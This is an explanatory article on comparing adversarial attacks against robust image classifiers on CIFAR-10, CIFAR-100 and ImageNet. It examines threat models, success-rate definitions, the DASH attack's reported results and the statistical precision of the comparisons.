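# Comparing adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with several robust models: design and reporting choices

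## What does it mean for one adversarial attack to beat another?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a procedure that alters a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Its true label stays the same, since an altered photo of a dog still shows a dog, and often a person cannot see the alteration. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first described the effect in image classifiers, and researchers have been publishing new attacks ever since.

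A paper that proposes an attack usually has a table comparing it with older ones. Often the authors run every attack on three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, against several robust models, which are classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. They then report the average attack success rate (ASR) and the average structural similarity index (SSIM). ASR is the share of counted images on which the attack causes a wrong label. SSIM measures how similar the original and altered images are, and equals 1 when they are identical.

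New attacks tend to outperform earlier ones in the papers that introduce them. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) re-tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*, and they criticize the literature for making each of these comparisons in a different set-up, with different settings and a different amount of computation. A reported win could therefore come from the attack or from the set-up, and readers cannot tell which from the two attacks' average results alone.

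### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Every attack works under a threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities. This three-part division comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019).

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole classifier, including its parameters, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send in images and read the answers. An attacker without white-box access can use a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial example on another classifier, the surrogate, and trying it on the target. White-box access can make a large difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a robust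 CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. One attack reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when computed on that classifier itself. The same attack reduced it only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training.

An attack can be untargeted (any wrong label counts as success) or targeted (only one particular wrong label counts). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran a one-step attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Its success rate was 99% when they counted the easiest wrong class for each image, 51% when they picked the wrong class at random, and 1% when they counted the hardest.

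An attacker's capabilities depend on how much it may change an image, so the size of a change has to be expressed as a number. Suppose an image has four pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and an attacker changes them by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, which is 0.04. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the summed squares, which is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. If another attacker changes all four values by 0.03, the ℓ∞ distance is only 0.03, but the ℓ2 distance is √(4 × 0.0009) = 0.06. The first attacker's change is smaller in ℓ2 distance and the second's is smaller in ℓ∞ distance, so a comparison of their sizes must specify the measure.

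The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the threat model permits. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞, a common choice on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to eight steps. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly matches what people see, and authors use SSIM in the hope of a closer match.

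### Greatest error or smallest change

Here, x is the image, y is its true label and δ is the change to the image. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. Attacks fall into two families because they solve two different problems.

A fixed-budget attack seeks the greatest error within a given budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

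A minimum-norm attack seeks the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen distance, and x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. For each image, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance. Researchers can convert distances into a fixed-budget result by counting how many are at most ε. They can also get distances from a fixed-budget attack by running it at many budgets and keeping the smallest one that works for each image. Cinà and colleagues did this with Auto-PGD, which tied for first place on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 with DDN, an attack designed to find small changes.

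Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a network of realistic size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a paper that accompanies a public leaderboard of robust models, points out that the computation is intractable in general (NP-hard even for networks with a single layer). An attack is therefore a search, and finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier has that weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

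Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The figure from any attack is an upper bound on the true value, so if two attacks work under exactly the same threat model, the one that leaves the lower accuracy is closer to the true value and is better in at least one clear sense. The comparison is harder when the threat models differ or when something besides accuracy also matters.

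### The attacks that turn up in most tables

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction, once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Tiny changes can do this much damage because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.1, FGSM made an undefended CIFAR-10 network mislabel 87.15% of images.

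Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the kind FGSM takes once. After each step, it projects the image back inside the budget and computes a new gradient. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point near the image and took steps of 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Their robust classifier's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The label "PGD" in a table therefore doesn't fully describe the attack, since changing only the number of steps lowered accuracy by about four points here.

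The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack belongs to the minimum-norm family. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty. The penalty compares the classifier's raw scores (logits) and reaches zero once the target class has the highest one. A small c tends to produce small changes that may fail, and a large c tends to produce larger changes that succeed, so the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. In their trials, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search over c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. Mądry and colleagues also label a row CW, but they used only the CW loss and ran PGD on it within a fixed budget, so the label can refer to an attack from either family.

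AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put it together because PGD often failed for dull reasons, such as a badly chosen step size. The parts are:

- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time resuming from the best point so far.
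- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine target classes in turn. Cross-entropy gradients can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident. This loss does not change when somebody rescales the classifier's scores, so it avoids that trap.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack from Croce and Hein's earlier *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also aimed at nine classes.
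- Square Attack, a black-box method by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. It tries square-shaped changes at random positions and needs no gradients.

Croce and Hein fixed all the settings, so the user has nothing to tune. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. On a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu, the four attacks, in the order above, reduced accuracy to 71.40%, 37.54%, 38.99% and 66.88%. Together they reduced it to 36.45%, lower than any single attack did, because they succeed on partly different images. The defence's own paper had reported 68.7%.

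### Why the models have to be robust

Success rates on undefended classifiers can hardly rank attacks, because almost every attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared attacks on such a classifier using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, counting any success regardless of the size of the change. For untargeted attacks under ℓ∞, FGSM, an iterated version of it and their own attack all succeeded on 100% of the pictures, with the same average distance of 0.004, about 1/255, even though FGSM is a crude one-step method and the other two are much more careful. Under ℓ2, their attack and the older DeepFool also both reached 100%, and only the distance separated them (0.32 for theirs, 0.91 for DeepFool).

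Most robust models come from adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples that the trainer keeps generating against its current version. Goodfellow and colleagues did it with FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general form as a problem inside a problem:

minimise over the classifier's parameters: the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

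The inner maximization is the same problem as the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimization trains the network. Training against a weak attack therefore gives a weak defence. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, their networks adapted to FGSM and showed no robustness to PGD.

A robust model can separate weak attacks from strong ones, as in the ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD, but strong attacks can still give very similar results. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75% under the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack. The widest gap is 47 images out of 10,000, so a single robust model is not much use for ranking attacks either.

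### The three datasets

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | varies; models resize, often to 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 | 1,000 | 50,000 (validation set) |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour images. CIFAR-10 has exactly 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes but the same total number of test images, so it has only 100 per class, according to the dataset description *CIFAR 100*. ImageNet images are far larger. At 299 × 299, a colour image has 268,203 values for the attacker to change, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR image. Researchers often test on only part of the ImageNet validation set. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, and Cinà and colleagues used 5,000.

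### Success, smallness and cost

One attack can beat another in at least three ways, even when both are run on the same images and models. Cinà and colleagues ran their attacks on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ with a cap of 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. With no limit on the size of the change, three of the attacks had similar success rates: the targeted version of Auto-PGD broke 100% of the images, a minimum-norm attack called PDPGD broke 99.8% and FGSM broke 97.6%.

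They also scored how close each attack came to the smallest changes that any attack in the benchmark had found, with 100 as a perfect match. Auto-PGD scored 97.6 and took 626 seconds, PDPGD scored 90.8 in 285 seconds, and FGSM scored 62.9 in 8 seconds. Auto-PGD is probably the better choice for measuring how robust a classifier is, despite its longer runtime. But FGSM is nearly 80 times faster, so it might well be preferable when training needs fresh adversarial examples at every step.

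The amount of computation is also the hardest of the three to compare. Carlini and Wagner report that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They did not report exact times because they had parallelised only some of the code and considered an unfair comparison worse than none.

One metric can affect another, so reporting them all and letting readers choose does not fully settle which attack is better. While designing their attack, Carlini and Wagner tried several penalties on MNIST, aiming at the hardest target class for each image. One penalty gave an average ℓ2 distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, while another gave 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. The averages covered only successes, so the first penalty looked better because it failed on the hard images. Averaging SSIM over successes alone can make an attack look better in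 the same way.

Researchers should decide what makes one attack better than another before they see the results. They could fix the distance, the budget and the number of passes, then rank attacks by the accuracy that remains. They could also require success on every image and rank attacks by the median size of the change. Both rules are defensible, but they may put different attacks first.

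## How is a comparison over three datasets and several robust models set up?

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DAASH*, compared a new attack with seven existing ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reported that theirs did best overall on both success and similarity. They later shortened the attack's name to DASH and presented it in *DASH* (CVPR 2026). Their main table has 56 rows, one for each of the eight attacks on each of seven robust models, with ten numbers per row. The table is fairly typical for a new attack, and readers can recompute most of its averages and headline figures from the numbers in it.

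### A learned mixture of older attacks

Newer attacks that aim for visual similarity instead of a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance are often less successful against robust models. Nafi and colleagues therefore tried to achieve both success and similarity with DASH (Differentiable Attack Search), which mixes older attacks.

The mixing happens in stages. In each stage, every attack in a pool starts from the current image and produces its own altered version. DASH takes a weighted average of these versions, value by value, and the next stage starts from the result:

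output of stage j = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · xⱼᵢ, where wⱼᵢ = exp(αⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(αⱼₖ)

Here xⱼᵢ is the version from attack i in stage j, and αⱼᵢ is a number that DASH learns. The exponentials make the weights positive and add up to 1. The pool in the main experiment has ten attacks, including FGSM, PGD, CW and FAB, plus an eleventh entry called "None", which presumably passes the image on unchanged. With three stages, that makes 33 weights.

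DASH learns the weights by gradient descent on this loss:

λ_asr · f_y(x_a) + λ_ssim · (1 − SSIM(x, x_a))

The first term contains the classifier's confidence in the true class, f_y, for the finished image x_a. The second grows as the finished image becomes less similar to the original, x. The two λ values set the relative weight of these terms. Suppose one mixture gives a confidence of 0.10 and an SSIM of 0.95, and another gives 0.02 and 0.90. If both λ values are 1, the losses are 0.15 and 0.12, so the second mixture is better. If λ_ssim is 2 instead, the losses are 0.20 and 0.22, so the first is better.

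An attacker trains the weights once for each target model, then uses the same mixture on every image. The example command on the code page (siege-research's *DASH*) trains them for 100 passes through the data.

### Models, rival attacks and defences

The seven robust models come from RobustBench. Three classify CIFAR-100, three classify CIFAR-10 and only one classifies ImageNet. The list from siege-research shows that the six CIFAR models are all Wide-ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and that the ImageNet model is a ResNet-18. Two of the training methods appear on both CIFAR datasets, so the seven models represent five methods. (Anyone looking them up should know that the models labelled Cui2024 in the table have names beginning with Cui2023 in RobustBench.)

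The seven rival attacks are a mixed group:

- CW and AutoAttack.
- DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM++, two descendants of FGSM whose designers mainly wanted adversarial examples that transfer to other models. DI-FGSM, for example, randomly resizes the image while it computes the attack.
- DiffPGD, DiffAttack and AdvAD, which draw on diffusion models, the image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. These are the attacks that aim at visual similarity.

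CW, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM++ are also in DASH's own pool, so DASH competes partly against its ingredients.

The comparison tests each attack on each model under five conditions. In the first, "Base", the image goes straight to the robust model. In the other four, a post-processing defence alters the image first. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which tends to contain much of the adversarial change. Total variation minimisation (TVM) smooths the image by optimisation. The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a network that adjusts the pixels until a second, fixed network confidently recognises a clean picture. The fourth defence is labelled "Ensemble". DASH learns its weights on the model without any of these defences.

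Besides ASR, SSIM (multiplied by 100) and the running time in seconds, the table has two more measures of visual quality, and lower is better for both. LPIPS passes the original and the altered image through a pretrained network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. FID compares two whole sets of images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the network's responses over each set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is therefore one number for the whole collection, while SSIM and LPIPS give a score for each image.

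### Reading one block

These are the results for the CIFAR-100 model labelled Cui2024. All columns except SSIM are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Base | JPEG | TVM | Ensemble | NRP | Avg. | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 65.20 | 65.49 | 65.35 | 65.55 | 57.03 | 63.72 | 92.08 |
| CW | 100.00 | 87.70 | 96.68 | 78.61 | 57.71 | 84.14 | 94.38 |
| PI-FGSM++ | 64.41 | 65.78 | 64.32 | 65.64 | 50.86 | 62.20 | 91.12 |
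| AutoAttack | 82.56 | 81.33 | 79.51 | 80.55 | 59.88 | 76.77 | 92.09 |
| DiffPGD | 76.20 | 76.00 | 75.80 | 75.60 | 75.40 | 75.80 | 91.15 |
| DiffAttack | 77.50 | 77.20 | 77.70 | 77.40 | 76.40 | 77.24 | 91.16 |
| AdvAD | 82.20 | 82.80 | 81.10 | 81.70 | 67.90 | 79.14 | 83.18 |
| DASH | 100.00 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 99.32 | 99.61 | 99.77 | 94.43 |

CW's average is (100.00 + 87.70 + 96.68 + 78.61 + 57.71) / 5 = 84.14, a mean over the five conditions on one model and one dataset. In a paper about three datasets, readers could easily mistake "average ASR" for a mean over models or datasets, but the main table reports neither.

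The average also hides differences between the attacks. CW ties with DASH for first place with no added defence but comes sixth of eight under the purifier, while DiffAttack has almost the same success rate in every column. Running times differ even more, from 0.11 seconds for CW to 0.96 for DASH and 12.44 for DiffAttack, presumably per image.

### Where the headline figures come from

In their abstract, Nafi and colleagues cite a 20.63% improvement in success rate as an example of DASH's advantage over attacks such as AdvAD. This figure is the difference between two success rates in the block above (99.77 − 79.14), so it is in percentage points. The relative improvement would be 26%. The comparison covers one model and one other attack, averaged over five conditions.

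The researchers didn't pick the model most favourable to DASH. Its lead over AdvAD ranges from 9.08 points on the ImageNet model to 40.22 on the CIFAR-10 model labelled Bartoldson2024, with the other five models in between. The choice of rival attack matters more here. AdvAD is a natural baseline for a paper about visual similarity, but CW has the higher average in this block, and DASH leads CW by 15.63 points.

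The abstract also reports improvements of about 11 in SSIM, 0.015 in LPIPS and 5.7 in FID. The SSIM and LPIPS figures match the same block, but the FID gap there is 45.67 − 41.08 = 4.59. The FID figure matches the CIFAR-100 model labelled Wang2023, where the gap is 47.29 − 41.59 = 5.70. The four numbers in that sentence therefore seem to come from two different models.

The table gives AutoAttack's average success rate on ImageNet as 91.56, but its five rates are 94.90, 94.30, 91.30, 90.30 and 72.60, which average 88.68. The error understates DASH's lead over the best rival, which Nafi and colleagues put at 5 points. With the corrected average, the best rival is DiffAttack at 89.18, nearly 8 points behind DASH.

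### DASH and CW side by side

CW dates from 2016, and on several columns it is DASH's closest competitor.

| Dataset | Model | Base ASR, CW | Base ASR, DASH | Avg. ASR, CW | Avg. ASR, DASH | SSIM, CW | SSIM, DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cui2024 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 84.14 | 99.77 | 94.38 | 94.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang2023 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.57 | 99.67 | 94.55 | 94.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Addepalli2022 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 84.18 | 99.22 | 94.94 | 95.05 |
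| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson2024 | 97.27 | 97.62 | 74.78 | 97.20 | 95.25 | 93.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cui2024 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 78.73 | 99.61 | 95.39 | 93.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang2023 | 98.90 | 98.93 | 76.36 | 98.71 | 95.25 | 92.91 |
| ImageNet | Salman2020 | 98.50 | 98.80 | 85.02 | 96.98 | 97.75 | 96.52 |

With no added defence, the two attacks differ by at most 0.35 points. Almost all of DASH's lead in average success comes from the four post-processing defences. On the first model, the purifier alone accounts for more than half of that lead.

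CW has a higher SSIM than DASH on all three CIFAR-10 models and on ImageNet, while DASH is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. The other visual measures don't always rank the two attacks the same way as SSIM. On the CIFAR-10 models, DASH has better LPIPS and FID. On the CIFAR-100 models, CW has a much better FID (32.49 against 41.08 on the first model). On ImageNet, CW is better on all three measures.

Nafi and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the pattern. CW's penalty drops to zero as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, so CW stops pushing the image further and the change stays small. DASH's loss keeps falling as confidence in the true class falls, even after the label is wrong, so during training the weights moved away from CW and towards attacks that keep pushing. An image well past the decision boundary is more likely to stay misclassified after JPEG compression or purification,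 but getting it there takes a larger change. CW's κ setting controls this safety margin, and the supplement to *DASH* (2026) gives κ = 0, meaning no margin, for CW as an ingredient.

### How much the stages and the pool contribute

Nafi and colleagues also varied the number of stages on the same CIFAR-100 model:

| Stages | Base ASR | Avg. ASR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.85 | 51.88 | 98.48 | 16.19 |
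| 2 | 100.00 | 99.49 | 94.59 | 43.28 |
| 3 | 100.00 | 99.77 | 94.43 | 41.08 |
| 4 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 93.22 | 47.56 |
| 5 | 100.00 | 99.98 | 92.92 | 48.25 |

With one stage, DASH has a lower average success rate than any of the seven attacks it is compared with, and a far higher SSIM. Averaging may be part of the reason, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, which preserves the image but weakens the attack. For example, if one attack moves a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.52 and another moves it from 0.50 to 0.47, averaging the results with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 returns it to 0.50.

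Nearly all the gain in success comes with the second stage. Nafi and colleagues suggest that a further stage helps the search escape poor solutions. That could be right, but a second stage also runs every attack again and gives the mixture another chance to alter the image, and the test does not separate these effects. SSIM drops from 98.48 to 94.59 at the same step, which is consistent with a larger change to the image.

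The contents of the pool matter less for success. With only PGD, CW and one FGSM variant, average success on this model was still 98.16%, though SSIM fell to 90.75. A pool of nine attacks had a lower success rate, 95.43%. Neither pool included "None". The three pools that did had SSIM scores between 93.33 and 94.43, higher than these two, probably because mixing in the unaltered image shrinks the change.

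The learned weights depend little on the model they were learned on. When Nafi and colleagues used the weights from the first CIFAR-100 model against the ImageNet model, average success was 99.55%, with an SSIM of 95.80. The weights learned on the ImageNet model itself gave 96.98% success and an SSIM of 96.52. So one mixture works on nearly every model, and training on the target seems to shift the balance between success and similarity more than improve both.

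### Trying the examples on other models

Nafi and colleagues separately tested transfer by computing adversarial examples on one CIFAR-100 model and trying them on the other two. With the first model as the surrogate, DASH had an average success rate of 84.62%, and the next best attack, DiffAttack, had 74.74%. With the Addepalli2022 model as the surrogate, AdvAD did slightly better than DASH, 64.70% to 63.30%.

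All three of these models are Wide-ResNets, so *DASH*'s supplement adds a transformer as a fourth. DASH examples from the Wide-ResNets succeeded against the transformer 62.83% to 73.20% of the time. This transfer test separates DASH's strong and weak cases much more clearly than the main table, where its success rate is close to 100% on every model.

### The choices behind the table

Another team could start from the same attacks and datasets and still produce quite different numbers. Its members would have to make at least these decisions:

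- **Which images to count.** Nafi and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 test images per dataset that the target model already classified correctly. Some rows probably cover a few more. With exactly 1,000 images, every success rate would be a whole number of tenths, as AdvAD's are in the block above. CW's 96.68% is not, but it matches 990 out of 1,024, and CW's other rates fit 1,024 as well. That is 16 full batches of 64, the batch size in the example command.
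- **How far each attack may go.** The ℓ∞ attacks in DASH's pool have a budget of 7/255. CW, a minimum-norm attack, has none, so a shared budget across the rows is not automatic.
- **How to tune.** For the rival attacks, Nafi and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result. For DASH, they fixed the settings of the ingredients, "to ensure fairness", and learned only the mixture. With two scores to balance, the "best" setting depends on how much similarity one would give up for more success.
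- **How long to run.** As an ingredient, PGD takes 10 steps and CW takes 100, far fewer than in Carlini and Wagner's own trials.
- **Whose code to use.** The ingredients come from Torchattacks, a public library that reimplements many attacks.
- **How to weight the conditions.** The undefended model and the four defences each count for a fifth of the average.
- **Which scores to report.** SSIM is both a column in the table and a term in DASH's loss. When Nafi and colleagues put LPIPS in the loss instead, average success barely moved (99.84%) and SSIM fell from 94.43 to 92.34.
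- **How often to repeat.** The main table gives single figures with no error bars. For a smaller black-box experiment on CIFAR-10, Nafi and colleagues used five separate sets of 1,000 images, and the SSIM scores had standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.20. DASH's SSIM leads over CW on CIFAR-100 are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.11, so a different sample of images might reverse some of them. A lead of 15 points in average success is far too large for that.

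## What exactly does an attack success rate count?

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images. The classifier labels 731 of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips 400 of those to a wrong label. Papers could report any of three success rates for this result:

| Name used here | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong over all | (N − C + F) / N | 66.9% |
| Newly wrong over all | F / N | 40.0% |
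| Newly wrong over correct | F / C | 54.7% |

N is the number of images, C is the number that the classifier gets right before the attack, and F is the number of those that it gets wrong after the attack. "Wrong over all" equals 1 − robust accuracy. It includes the 269 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, on the assumption that it still gets them wrong afterward.

The 400 is invented, but the 731 comes from *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), which used one ImageNet validation image from each of the 1,000 classes. The robust model XCiT-S12 labelled 731 of them correctly.

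On these images, an attack that does nothing scores 26.9% on "wrong over all", and a perfect attack scores only 73.1% on "newly wrong over all". "Newly wrong over correct" always ranges from 0% to 100%, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifier was before the attack. Readers can convert between the three if they know the accuracy before and after the attack. Here, "newly wrong over correct" is 1 − 33.1/73.1, or 54.7%. Carlini and colleagues want papers to report accuracy without an attack anyway, since a defence that greatly reduces it may be useless.

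### Different counts under the same name

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) calculate attack success rate (ASR) over all samples and treat it as the attacker's counterpart to robust accuracy. They report an ASR of 100% for several attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with 87% accuracy, so they can't be counting only the samples the model classified correctly before the attack, which would limit the rate to 87%.

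*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper about attacks on radar image classifiers, uses "newly wrong over correct" and notes that other papers call the same quantity the fooling rate or the error rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses it too, and also reports accuracy over all samples. In one experiment on the stability of Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues computed the failure rate over initially correct images on ImageNet but over all images on MNIST.

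Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers use a looser rule and count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong. Under this rule, an attack could succeed by correcting the classifier's mistake.

*SoK* (2024), a paper on how to describe what attackers know, objects that the plain success rate "rewards attacking already poorly performing models". It proposes the error rate on unaltered images as a baseline. Subtracting that baseline from the "wrong over all" rate gives the "newly wrong over all" rate, 66.9 − 26.9 = 40.0%.

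### When the denominator changes the ranking

If two attacks are run on the same model and images, N and C are fixed, so all three formulas rank the attacks the same way, but the gap between their success rates depends on the formula. Shirian and colleagues ran two attacks on the 731 images under a budget on the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. A version of Auto-PGD succeeded on 20.79% and an attack called SLIDE on 6.02%, which works out to 152 and 44 images.

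| | Auto-PGD (ℓ1) | SLIDE | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong over all | 42.1% | 31.3% | 10.8 |
| Newly wrong over all | 15.2% | 4.4% | 10.8 |
| Newly wrong over correct | 20.8% | 6.0% | 14.8 |

Auto-PGD looks about three and a half times as successful as SLIDE in the bottom row, but only about a third more successful in the top row.

The choice of definition can even change which model looks easier to attack. If an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 50% and another's from 73% to 45%, the second model is the easier target by "wrong over all" (55% against 50%), but the first is easier by "newly wrong over correct" (47% against 38%). This matters for comparisons across the three datasets because accuracy before the attack varies so much between them. The CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-S12 labelled 9,006 of 10,000 images correctly, so an attack that does nothing scores 9.9% by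 "wrong over all". On ImageNet, it scores 26.9%.

The DASH comparison avoids the problem by sampling only images that the target model already gets right. This makes N and C equal, so all three formulas agree. However, each model may then face different images. In Shirian and colleagues' study, two undefended ImageNet models labelled 766 and 800 of the same 1,000 images correctly, compared with 731 for the robust one. A difference in success rate between two models could therefore come partly from the images.

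### The DEEPSEC case

The most misleading denominators depend on the attack itself. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found this error in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing many attacks and defences in one set-up.

DEEPSEC computed adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested the defended models only on the examples that had fooled it. LLC, an attack that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, had fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images. ILLC, the iterated and much stronger version, had fooled it on all 1,000. Against one adversarially trained model, LLC then succeeded with 39% of its 134 examples and ILLC with 16.3% of its 1,000, so the weaker attack appeared to be more than twice as successful.

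LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on about 163. That doesn't quite prove that ILLC was better on this model, because nobody replayed LLC's other 866 examples, and some of them might have worked. The percentages can't be compared at all. A fair test would use either all 1,000 images for both attacks or the same 134 for both.

The same problem can arise in any transfer test. If each attack's denominator includes only the images on which it fooled the surrogate, a weak attack is scored on a small set of easy images and a strong attack on a larger set that includes hard ones.

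### How precise is a rate from 1,000 images?

Even with the right denominator, 1,000 images are only a sample. Suppose the attack would succeed on a share p of a very large collection of similar images. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The mean score is p, and the variance of one score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller, so its standard error is

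SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, that is √(0.16 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a reported 80% means roughly 80 ± 2.5. Here are the same margins, in points, for other rates and sample sizes:

| Counted images | Rate of 50% | Rate of 80% | Rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 | ± 7.8 | ± 4.3 |
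| 1,000 | ± 3.1 | ± 2.5 | ± 1.4 |
| 5,000 | ± 1.4 | ± 1.1 | ± 0.6 |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.8 | ± 0.4 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Here n is the rate's denominator, so the 54.7% in the opening example, measured on 731 images, has a margin of ± 3.6 points, and LLC's 39%, measured on 134 images, has a margin of ± 8.3 points.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the estimated standard error is zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. Shirian and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which handle these cases better. A Wilson interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from p itself. For 1,000 successes out of 1,000, it runs from 99.6% to 100%. DASH and CW both scored 100.00% on the undefended CIFAR-100 models, but either attack could still have a slightly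 higher true success rate than the other.

### Two attacks on the same images

Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two attacks that ran on the same images, because only the images where one attack succeeds and the other fails help to show which attack is better.

Shirian and colleagues tested two versions of Auto-PGD on an undefended model, using 700 ImageNet images. Both versions had the same ℓ1 budget, but one also capped the change to each value at 64/255. They ran each version five times per image and kept the candidate with the highest loss.

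| | Uncapped succeeds | Uncapped fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Capped succeeds** | 643 | 18 |
| **Capped fails** | 4 | 35 |

The capped version succeeded on 661 images (94.4%, Wilson interval 92.5% to 95.9%) and the uncapped one on 647 (92.4%, Wilson interval 90.2% to 94.2%). The uncapped attack could have used every change the capped one found, so it must have searched less well. The intervals overlap, and a test that treats the two rates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the two-point gap looks like it could easily be luck.

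McNemar's test uses only the 22 images in the off-diagonal cells. If the two versions were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would be 0.0043. The paired test therefore provides fairly strong evidence of a difference from the same data.

Pairing doesn't always help this much. The same two success rates could have come from 608 images on which both succeed, 53 on which only the capped version does, 39 on which only the uncapped version does, and none on which both fail. The p-value would then be above 0.1. Readers can't tell which case occurred from the two percentages alone, so authors need to publish the outcome for each image, or at least the four counts.

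The percentages alone can show that a lead is too small to be significant. Even if the same attack does better on every image where the results differ, five such images give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031. With 1,000 images, a lead of less than 0.6 points therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level. DASH's leads over CW with no added defence are all smaller than that, so none of them is significant.

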